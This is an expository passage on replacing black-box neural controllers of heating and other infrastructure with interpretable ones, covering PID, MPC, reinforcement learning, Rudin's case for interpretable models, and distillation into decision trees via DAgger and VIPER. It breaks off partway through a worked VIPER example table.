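# Interpretable and distilled controllers as replacements for black-box control of infrastructure

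## What infrastructure controllers do and what makes one a black box

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a physical system and sets its inputs, such as valves, switches or motor speeds. Controllers run heating plants, power grids, traffic signals and data-centre cooling. An early example is the egg incubator Cornelis Drebbel built in the 17th century, in which alcohol expanded as the air warmed and opened a lid to let heat out. Most energy devices still run on simple rules (Ruddick, 2026, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*). More recently, researchers have trained neural networks as controllers by trial and error, usually in simulation.

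Nobody can read a neural network of useful size and predict what it will do next. Interpretable controllers, the proposed substitutes, each have a policy (the rule that turns the measured state into an action) that a person can follow. Engineers write some of these policies by hand and produce others by automatic search or by distillation, which means training a simple policy to imitate a neural network.

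### The control loop

A heat pump that keeps a house warm illustrates all the parts of a control loop. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated house in Brussels from BOPTEST, a public set of virtual buildings for comparing controllers. A 15 kW heat pump warms the 192 m² house through the floor. Every 15 minutes the controller reads the room temperature (the measurement), compares it with a target (the setpoint, say 21 °C) and sets the compressor anywhere between off and full speed (the action). The weather and the heat from a family of five also change the temperature, whatever the controller does, and engineers call such influences disturbances. The next measurement reflects the combined effect of the action and the disturbances, and the loop starts again.

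Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the simplest useful description of the physics:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_{\text{out}}-T}{R}+Q_{\text{pump}}+Q_{\text{people}}+Q_{\text{sun}}$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature, $C$ is the heat the building stores per degree, and $R$ is the resistance of its walls to heat loss. The last three terms are heat flowing in. A large $C$ makes the house slow to change temperature. Engineers express this slowness as a time constant, the time a system takes to complete 63.2% of its response to a sudden change. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) fitted a slightly more detailed version of the equation to an occupied house in Indiana, and their values imply a time constant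 of about four and a half hours. Underfloor heating adds more delay, because the heat has to warm the floor first. Because of these delays, a controller has to start heating before the room is cold.

Larger plants arrange their control loops in layers. Fast loops at the bottom hold a temperature, pressure or flow at its setpoint, and a supervisory controller above them picks the setpoints. An action can therefore be a compressor speed, as in the Brussels house, or a new setpoint for the loop below, as in the Indiana one. The difference matters for risk because the lower loop still runs the equipment when a supervisory controller picks a poor setpoint.

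### Four controllers for one heat pump

In rule-based control, a heat pump's compressor might run at full speed when the room falls below 21 °C and stop when it passes 21.5 °C. This needs one temperature sensor and two thresholds chosen by an engineer. Rules can also include electricity prices, but *Comprehensive Review on the Control of Heat Pumps for Energy Flexibility* (2025) points out that they do not aim for the best possible result.

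**PID control.** Instead of switching between extremes, a PID controller sets the action in proportion to how far off the system is, how long it has been off, and how fast the error is changing. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a controller that acts continuously. One that acts in steps of length $\Delta t$, like the heat pump's, computes

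$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\,\Delta t\sum_{i=0}^{k}e_i+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{\Delta t}$$

where $u_k$ is the action at step $k$ and the error $e_k$ is the setpoint minus the current value. The three terms are the proportional, the integral and the derivative, hence the name. Suppose the setpoint is 21.2 °C, the room is at 20.2 °C and $K_p$ is 0.3. The first term then asks for 30% of full compressor speed. On its own this term would leave the room slightly cold for ever, because at zero error it asks for zero heat while the walls go on losing some. The integral term fixes that: it grows as long as any error persists. The derivative term damps overshoot, and many installations leave it out, which gives a PI controller. Someone has to tune the coefficients, but the method needs no model of the house and no forecast. According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues it remains the most widely used controller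 in industry. It has limits: a basic PID loop handles one input and one output, and it does not look ahead. If the setpoint rises at 20:00, when the family comes home, the heat pump speeds up at 20:00 and not before.

**Model predictive control.** MPC does look ahead. At every step a solver searches for the best sequence of actions over a planning horizon of $N$ steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\big[\ell(u_j)+w\,c(x_{j+1})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{j+1}=f(x_j,u_j,d_j)$$

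The search starts from the current state $x_0$. The term $\ell$ is the energy used, $c$ is the number of degrees the room is outside its comfort range, and the weight $w$ sets how heavily those degrees count against energy. The function $f$ is a model of the house, and $d_j$ is the forecast of weather and other disturbances. The controller carries out only $u_0$, then takes a new measurement and plans again. Liebeskind and colleagues used a horizon of 24 hours, or 96 steps.

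Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model, a forecast and a solver that finishes in time. In one simulation study, the model tracked five temperatures, including those of the walls and floor. The researchers fitted it on two weeks of recorded operation and checked it on the next two, when its typical error was 0.25 °C. They used exact forecasts, which are available only in simulation. When Ruddick ran MPC on real home hardware, it did worse than in simulation because the live input data were not reliable enough.

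**Reinforcement learning.** RL finds a policy by trial and error. In a state $s$ (temperatures, time of day, forecasts) the policy takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, a single number. Liebeskind and colleagues used $r=-\ell-w\,c$, which is the MPC cost with its sign reversed. So the goal can be identical, and only the way of reaching it differs. Training aims at the highest return, the total reward the policy collects while it runs the system. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ just below one:

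$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k+1},\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t\mid s,a\,]$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and 15-minute steps, a cold room tomorrow at this hour counts for about 38% of a cold room now. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the controller had correct Q-values it could simply take the action with the highest one. A common way to learn them is to correct the estimate after every step:

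$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the highest estimated value for the next state $s'$. The factor $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Temperatures vary continuously, so a table can't hold a value for every state. Deep RL instead uses a neural network to approximate the Q-values, the policy, or both.

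RL can need a lot of training experience. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each learner for 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of heating, by running 128 copies of a fast simulator in parallel. Other RL controllers need much less. The one that Mulayim and colleagues installed in the Indiana house started from a physics-based thermal model and a month of recorded data, without a simulator. They estimated that a new installation would take two days of control work, compared with five for MPC, and that either would also need four days of instrumentation and commissioning.

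*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods as nearly complementary. MPC does its heavy computing while the plant runs, and RL does it beforehand. If the objective changes, an engineer can edit one term of the MPC problem, whereas an RL policy may need retraining.

### Two senses of "black box"

The widely cited *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defined a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A controller can meet either condition without the other. A PID loop has only three coefficients, but it is still a black box to the plant's staff if the manufacturer keeps them secret. Mulayim and colleagues had a similar problem with a heat pump. Their controllers planned how much power it should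 draw, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints, in half-degree steps. The manufacturer's own control system determined the rest, and the heat pump sometimes drew a very different amount of power from the one planned. Manufacturers could remove this kind of opacity by disclosing how their controllers work.

Disclosure does nothing for a policy that is too complicated. For a concrete case, take the inputs and outputs from An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, a study of heating and cooling control. The policy receives six numbers: room temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, solar radiation and the number of people present. It must pick one of nine heating setpoints, the whole degrees from 15 to 23 °C. Between them put two hidden layers of 256 units, the size that Liebeskind and colleagues used. Each unit multiplies all its inputs by weights,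 adds them up with a constant, and in the hidden layers replaces a negative result with zero. The network's parameters are these weights and constants:

- first hidden layer: 6 × 256 + 256 = 1,792
- second hidden layer: 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792
- output layer: 256 × 9 + 9 = 2,313

The network therefore has 69,897 parameters, very few by current standards. An engineer can print them all, but none represents anything in the building the way $R$ represents the insulation of its walls. The controller's response to a cold, sunny morning depends on thousands of them together.

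A controller becomes hard to understand because of its size. Ruddick gives the example of a home battery that charges at 1 kW when a sensor detects sun and discharges at 1 kW when it does not, and writes this policy as a neural network with two weights, a linear formula and a decision tree. All three behave identically and are easy to follow. Model predictive control (MPC) can also be either interpretable or a black box, depending on the model it uses. Its plans are fairly easy to explain when the model is physical, but the conventional controller that An and colleagues set out to replace planned with a neural network model of the building, and they class it as a black box.

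### Decision trees, copies and what it takes to read them

A decision tree is a policy made of yes-or-no tests. Each test is a node, and each final action is a leaf. For the heat pump, a small tree might first test whether the room is below 21.2 °C. If it is not, the compressor stays off. If it is, a second node tests whether the room is below 20.5 °C, and the compressor runs at full speed if so and at 40% otherwise. This tree has two nodes and three leaves. Its depth, the largest number of tests between the top and any leaf, is two. Ruddick's trees for the Brussels house could test the electricity price, the room temperature, the two comfort limits and the time of the week, and each leaf set one of eleven compressor levels.

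Distillation is one way to get such a tree. Engineers collect many states, record the action that the neural network (the teacher) picks in each, and fit a tree (the student) to these pairs. Fidelity is the share of states in which the student picks the same action as the teacher. At 90% fidelity, a student making 96 decisions a day would differ from the teacher on about ten of them.

Rudin uses the 90% figure to criticize the practice of leaving a black box in charge and using a second model to explain it. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she argues, one can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. This objection does not apply when a student replaces its teacher, because the tree then runs the heat pump and anyone who reads the tree is reading the real policy. The ten disagreements could still worsen performance, depending on when they occur, though ten small differences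 on a mild afternoon are harmless.

Readability in this sense is usually called simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. For trees, he distinguished the work needed to follow a single decision from the amount there is to read in the whole policy. A full tree of depth ten has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but any one decision passes through only ten of the tests. The network above uses all its weights for every action, which takes 69,376 multiplications. The heat pump needs a new action every 15 minutes, but a person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need eight days without sleep to calculate one.

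The two measures matter to different people. A technician who wants to know why the compressor stopped needs one path through the tree, while an engineer who must approve the controller needs all of them. Researchers often report only one number. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes the number of leaves as a common yardstick, but this measures the size of the whole tree, not the length of a path. A cap on depth, used in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), limits both, though loosely, since each extra level can double the number of leaves. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured the two separately. They rewrote each policy as a plain step-by-step program, then timed how long it took to compute one action and recorded the program's size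 in bytes. Both measurements are stand-ins for human effort, and the researchers ran no new tests with people. Lipton warned that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Why opacity matters to the people who run a plant

Operators have to notice when a controller goes wrong, find out why, and take over if necessary. The Indiana house shows the first two. Mulayim and colleagues' RL controller kept updating its thermal model as it ran, and one parameter, the effective area through which sunlight warms the house, drifted below zero, which would mean that sunlight cooled the building. The researchers caught the error because the parameter had a physical meaning and an impossible value. The same error spread across 69,897 weights would not be visible in this way. An and colleagues replayed one day ten times, with identical weather, through the conventional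 controller they were studying. At one moment it had more than a 10% chance of choosing 15 °C and the same for 22 °C. That spread came from a random search inside the planner, not the size of the network, but an operator looking at the setpoints could hardly tell it from a fault. Taking over is even harder for someone who cannot tell what the controller was about to do, or which of its past actions are still taking effect through the floor.

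### Where the proposals part

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. Some control researchers use a neural network as a teacher, distill it into a decision tree, and run the tree. Others search directly for a short formula or program. Advocates of linear and physics-based controllers doubt that most plants need a neural network. Residual policies keep a classical controller as the main controller and add a learned correction of limited size. In a related approach, Gu and colleagues used RL only to find two good settings for a simulated industrial process, then fixed those settings and left the rest to a PI controller. Opponents of replacing the neural network would instead test it hard and add action filters, which are fixed checks that block or change any action that would break a safety limit.

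These positions differ on how much performance deep RL adds, how closely a readable copy can follow the neural network it imitates, and how large a readable policy can grow before nobody can check it. The answers depend on one another. If the network barely beats a well-tuned PID loop, the fidelity of its copy hardly matters. A faithful copy may also be as hard to check as the network if it needs a decision tree with thousands of leaves.

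## The argument that high-stakes systems should use interpretable models

The best-known case against black boxes is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* by the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which is mainly about predictions in criminal justice and medicine, such as which defendants will be arrested again. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box is a second model that must sometimes be wrong, that an interpretable model is often just as accurate, and that people can find and fix its mistakes more easily. She concludes that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to show that no interpretable model would suffice. Power grids and heating plants are also high-stakes systems, but they differ from most of Rudin's examples because a controller's decisions change the situations it faces next.

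### Explaining a black box and replacing it

Rudin distrusts second models that explain a black box because a simple model that agreed with the black box everywhere could replace it, so a model that only explains it must be wrong somewhere. This argument applies at any level of agreement below 100%, not just at 90% agreement.

Even a model that closely matches a black box's outputs doesn't reveal how the black box works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could have produced such scores without using race.

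A decision tree that imitates a neural network can give a misleading explanation of what the network does. Suppose the tree turns a house's heating down at noon. The network may be responding to sunlight, which is usually strongest around then. If the network controls the heating and the tree only explains it, nobody will notice the mistake until a dark day. If the tree controls the heating, the house will still be cold on dark days, but an engineer can find the noon rule and change it.

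### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns such as age or cable type, and she accepts that neural networks have large advantages on images. One of her examples is her own work, begun in 2007, on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City's power grid from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from power engineers, who could read the simple models and point out errors in the data. However, the models only forecast where equipment would fail and did not control the grid.

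FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released a credit dataset for a competition on explaining black boxes, because the organizers thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-layer neural network predicted loan defaults correctly in 72.2% of test cases. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, reached 73.1%. A decision tree with seven leaves, which took eight seconds to compute, reached about 72%.

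Readable models also make mistakes easier to catch. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, typed in from a survey. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offenses, did about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county, and anyone can quickly check its inputs. The same error calculation applies to a controller that reads 130 sensors.

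Interpretable models are harder to design. Finding the best small decision tree is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable in it. Rudin answers that when the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

### The Rashomon set

Why would simple models so often keep up? Rudin's explanation starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed in 2001 that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models that come close to the best one:

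$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of models under consideration, $\hat L(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest such error, and $\theta$ is the extra error allowed. The Rashomon ratio is the share of $\mathcal F$ that falls in this set.

Semenova and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the ratio of good models to all models matters. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, and 526 are picked at random to represent the simple ones, the chance that all 526 are bad is about $0.99^{526}$, or one in 200. They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so their main theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions.

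The first condition is that every good complex model $f_2$ has a simple model $f_1$ within some small distance $\delta$ of it. Small trees, for instance, can approximate larger ones. The second is that the error changes smoothly, by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. Together they give

$$\hat L(f_1)\le \hat L(f_2)+K\delta$$

so the simple neighbor is almost as good. If the Rashomon set is large, it has room for many good models that lie more than $2\delta$ apart, and each has a simple neighbor of its own. The theorem then guarantees many simple, accurate models.

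The argument depends heavily on the first condition, which nearly assumes the conclusion that there is a simple model close to every good one. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. Their alternative, which the later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats, is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

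Noise also favors simpler models. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), random variation in the outcomes makes complex models fit chance patterns in the data. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler classes of models, where a larger share perform well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. For example, whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, and complicated neural networks dominate on such problems.

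This limit matters for distillation because a neural teacher that always picks the same action in the same state produces labels without noise, even though weather and people make the building's behavior noisy. A student tree trained on those labels has to reproduce every detail of the teacher's policy, including those that don't affect comfort or energy use. The Rashomon argument therefore gives more reason to expect a simple policy with a good return than one with high fidelity to the teacher.

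### From single predictions to control

Semenova and colleagues assume that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That is reasonable for loan applications, since a wrong prediction about one applicant doesn't change the next applicant. It is less reasonable for a heating controller, because its actions affect the conditions it faces later. If it underheats a house in the morning, the house will be colder at noon.

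Errors can therefore compound. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first one. Over a day of 96 decisions, an average of about 35 come at or after that first mistake, compared with about one if each mistake affected only its own step. Over two days, the average is about 107 of 192, so doubling the run roughly triples the number of affected decisions. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) describes this growth as quadratic and cites it as a reason to learn a readable policy directly instead of by imitation.

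In many plants, errors compound less than in this worst case. The Indiana house has a time constant of about four and a half hours, so a 1 °C error shrinks to about 0.07 °C after twelve hours, even if the controller does nothing special to correct it. But a battery that the controller empties too early stays empty until something recharges it. How far errors compound depends on the plant as well as the policy, so a fidelity figure from one system is weak evidence about another.

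Limiting a policy to a small tree also changes which action is best. If one leaf covers every state in which the room is below 20.5 °C, the controller must use the same compressor speed for all of them, whether it is a freezing night or a sunny morning. The best speed depends on which of these situations is more common, which depends partly on the controller's earlier actions. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* that the best tree policy can depend on the starting conditions and even on the whole history. A policy without the size limit avoids both dependencies because it can choose an action separately for each state.

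Alongside their proof, Grand-Clément and colleagues warn against computing the best unrestricted policy and fitting a tree to it, because an action that is best under that policy may not be best if the tree can't take the right actions afterward. A neural controller might let a house cool in the afternoon because it will preheat the house at the right time before the family returns. A small tree that can copy the cooling but not the preheating would do better to keep the house warm. They instead worked backward from the last decision, choosing each tree to work well with the trees that would follow it. They used this method to design rules for allocating scarce ventilators to COVID-19 patients. In simulations based on 807 patients in New York, these rules led to up to 25% fewer excess deaths than the state's official guidelines. The guidelines were also simple rules, so the comparison shows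 that better design can improve a readable policy, but not how such a policy would compare with a black box.

Later work on imitation tries to account for return. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) derives a bound on the performance gap between a simple policy and the expert it imitates, then trains the simple policy to improve that bound, with more emphasis on the states that matter.

### What small policies cost in sequential decisions

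Sequential problems can also have many good policies, and some of the evidence favors Rudin's argument. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off between tree size and performance with a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more. It steers the robot away from an awkward corner of the maze but chooses some poor moves when the robot is in that corner.

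The method searches for the tree with the best return at a given depth, instead of copying a policy computed beforehand. On one test problem with a million states, an existing tool converted an optimal policy into a tree with about 393,000 tests. The new search found an equally good policy with no tests. It always uses the same action, and chooses at random wherever that action isn't available. The first tree was large because of the particular policy the tool copied, even though the problem itself was easy.

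On other problems, the smaller trees did perform worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored policies on a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best possible policy. On a communication benchmark called consensus, a tree 38 times smaller than the converted one scored above 0.93. On a larger maze, a tree 25 times smaller scored only 0.76, because a good policy there needed more than eight levels. The method also requires a complete model, meaning a list of states and the probability of every transition between them. It handled up to about a million states, but a building described by six measurements with 20 possible values each would have 64 million.

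*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reported that, on small problems, trees of depth three often came close to the best possible return when optimized directly, while trees that imitated a complex policy did worse. In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (2018), tree policies for deciding when to exercise a financial option came within 1.5% of an upper bound on the best possible reward. That problem has only two actions, stop and continue.

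In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that a maze with $k$ box-shaped obstacles in $d$ dimensions always has an optimal policy that is a tree whose depth grows as $\log k+2^d$. The proof relies on the fact that a maze usually has many shortest routes. Some of them run between a small set of corner points, and a tree can describe those routes compactly. In two or three dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few levels. In six dimensions, the second term is already 64, and the theorem no longer guarantees a tree that a person could read. Kohler and colleagues also point out that each test in these trees is a linear formula, and that nobody has shown that people find such trees interpretable.

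Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks, and their results suggest that the performance lost by using an interpretable policy varies with the task. A decision tree gave the best balance of simplicity and return on the video game Pong, while a small neural network did on a lunar-landing task. On Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs, none of the small policies reached the target score. Among the tasks' properties, the number of inputs best predicted how simple a good policy could be. This is a reason to expect readable control to be easier for a room with six measurements than for a grid with hundreds of lines. However, all of the tasks were games or simulated machines, and the largest trees had only 128 nodes.

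Researchers have only recently applied the term "Rashomon effect" to sequential decisions, and with a narrower meaning. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use it for policies that behave identically but work differently inside. They trained 100 neural networks on the same data to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using software that calculates every possible course of events, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically, yet the networks gave different weight to inputs such as fuel and position.

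The researchers then gave five of these networks longer tasks. At seven jobs, one still succeeded every time, one succeeded 94% of the time, one 18%, and two never did. At nine jobs, all five failed. Every policy in the experiment was a neural network, so the results provide no evidence that a simple policy exists. They do support Rudin's worry about hidden flaws, because perfect scores under the original conditions did not show which networks would succeed at a harder task. Readable policies with equal test scores could differ in the same way, but an engineer could at least compare their rules for low fuel.

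### Two objections

Lipton objects that interpretability has no single meaning, so a rule requiring it is hard to apply. Rudin agrees that there is no single meaning and says each field needs its own definition. For example, she says the number of terms in a model is a useful measure only for some kinds of data. This makes her position more flexible but also harder to test. Her claim that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box rests partly on a broad definition of "interpretable".

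A regulator that requires interpretable controllers would have to choose how to measure interpretability, and an operator could pass or fail depending on the measure. Kohler and colleagues used two measures and found that trees took less time than neural networks to compute one action, but that some networks were smaller as whole policies. A workable rule would have to specify what a person must be able to do with the controller, for example that a shift engineer must be able to predict the next setpoint within a minute.

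Another objection is that people may trust a model too much because it is simple. A five-line heating policy looks sensible, so a reader may approve it without noticing that it ignores the outdoor temperature. Rudin thinks readers do notice. She and her colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because they spot flaws they want to fix. She also points out that many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which would be obvious if the model were public.

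I expect such omissions to be harder to spot than wrong rules, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

Her evidence also comes from analysts who were building models, not from operators approving a finished controller. Only studies with such operators can settle the matter, and until then a readable policy needs the same testing as a neural network.

### Who should have to prove what

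Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. She accepts that the stronger rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would help.

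The stronger rule is difficult to apply to controllers because it is hard to prove whether a good interpretable policy exists. Mansour and colleagues note that one might exist even for Go or chess without anyone having found it. If operators had to prove that no such policy exists, hardly any neural controller would be allowed. If regulators had to produce one, the neural controller would be allowed whenever nobody had searched hard enough. The weaker rule avoids this problem because it requires only a comparison. The operator of a heating network could run a well-tuned PID controller, MPC with a physical model and a small decision tree through the same simulated winter as the neural controller, and publish the energy use and comfort of each.

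Comparing readable controllers with black-box ones would test the part of Rudin's argument that is most uncertain for infrastructure, the claim that readable policies perform as well. The answer can differ between a house and a power grid. Rudin's point that an imperfect explanation must sometimes mislead applies to any black box, whatever it controls. Whether people find faults more easily in readable policies is also an empirical question, but testing it takes experiments with operators. Where to put the burden of proof is a value judgment, though its consequences depend on those measurements. If a small tree matches the neural network, requiring the tree sacrifices almost no performance, but if the network would save a city a tenth of the heating energy used under the tree, the requirement would forgo that saving every winter.

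## Training a neural controller and copying it into a decision tree

Distillation fits a decision tree to copy a neural network trained by RL, and the tree then runs the plant instead of the network. The methods differ mainly in which states they use to fit the tree and how heavily they weight a mistake in each state.

### The case for a neural teacher

RL improves a neural network in many small steps. A slight change to one weight changes the output slightly, so an algorithm can calculate which changes raise the return. This doesn't work for a decision tree, where moving a threshold from 21.0 to 21.1 °C has no effect unless the room temperature falls between the two, and then the action flips. Trying every tree isn't practical either. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* estimates that a maze with only 144 states has about $10^{14}$ possible trees of depth three.

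Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known distillation method, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They attribute the success of neural networks to ease of training, since a large enough decision tree can also represent a very complicated policy. If they are right, engineers need the network only during training and can then switch to a tree, which is easier to read and to verify by computer. They tried the method on cart-pole, a standard task in which the controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. An older method that trains a tree policy without a teacher reached about 104 of 200 points after 200,000 practice runs. A tree copied from a network scored the full 200 and contained only one yes/no test.

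A teacher also provides better data than a plant's records do, because it can supply an action for any state, including states that have never occurred. Many networks supply Q-values as well. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) found that, in image and other classification problems, a tree trained with a network's help generalized better than one trained on the original data alone. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that an algorithm with access to a suitable network's internals can extract a tree faster than the best known algorithms can learn one from data. VIPER and its relatives, however, use only the network's outputs.

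### Behavior cloning and CART

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to copy a teacher. Engineers run the teacher, record each state and the action it took, and fit a tree to the records. They usually fit it with CART, an algorithm named after the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. CART starts with all the records in one group, tries every threshold on every measurement, and splits the group where the two parts come out purest. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index,

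$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group's records with action $k$. It is zero when all the records have the same action and 0.5 for an even mix of two. CART then splits each part in the same way until the tree reaches its size limit, and gives each leaf the most common action among its records.

CART never revises an earlier split, so the resulting tree can perform poorly. In one problem in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, the right action depends on two measurements together, so no first split helps on its own. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best possible policy, VIPER, which uses CART, scored 0.34 on this problem, although a tree of the same depth can score 1.

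Errors also compound under behavior cloning, because the student learns only from states that the teacher visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case as

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the teacher, $\hat\pi$ is the student, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the teacher's states in which the student chooses a different action. With 1% disagreement over a day of 96 steps, the bound allows the student to cost up to 92 more than the teacher. The maximum possible cost is 96, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

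### DAgger: learning from the student's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data while the student is in control:

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the action the teacher would have taken in each of those states, and add the results to the dataset.
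4. Fit a new student to the whole dataset, and go back to step 2.

If a student lets the house get too cold, the next dataset includes cold rooms and the actions the teacher would take to warm them. Step 3 would be slow and expensive with a human expert as the teacher, but a neural network can label thousands of states in a second. After a fixed number of rounds, the engineers keep the student that performs best in a separate test.

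If $\varepsilon$ is now the rate of disagreement on the student's own states, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterward. In a house that recovers quickly, $u$ might be 3, and 1% disagreement would then add at most about 3 over the day, instead of 92. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the day, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

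In their study of small policies, Kohler and colleagues also found that DAgger produced better students than behavior cloning, both on simple control tasks and on simulated robots. The students almost always matched their teachers on the simple tasks, but the average student did worse than its teacher on the robots and on Atari games, regardless of the copying method.

### VIPER: counting costly mistakes more

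DAgger treats all disagreements alike. A heating controller makes many choices that hardly matter, and a small tree that spends its few tests on them has none left for the choices that do. Bastani and colleagues therefore give each state a weight:

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the teacher is in control throughout. The second term is the expected return if the controller takes the worst possible action once and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the most that a single mistake in that state can reduce the expected return. Q-DAgger is DAgger with each disagreement multiplied by this weight. VIPER adapts Q-DAgger to trees. Before each fit, it draws a new dataset from the collected records, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then runs CART unmodified on that dataset.

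Suppose a heat pump can only be on or off, and the student has visited three kinds of state in ten steps. The Q-values in this example are invented.

| State | Room | Power price | Visits | Q(off) | Q(heat) | Weight | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room, cheap power | 21.5 °C | 10 cents | 5 | −4.0 | −4.2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Cool room, cheap power | 20.5 °C | 10 cents | 4 | −6.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 | 40% |
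| Cool room, expensive power | 20.5 °C | 60 cents | 1 | −6.0 | −11.0 | 5.0 | 50% |

The teacher takes the action with the higher Q-value, so it heats only when the room is cool and power is cheap. The student is a tree that can test only one condition, either that the room is below 21 °C or that power costs less than 35 cents.

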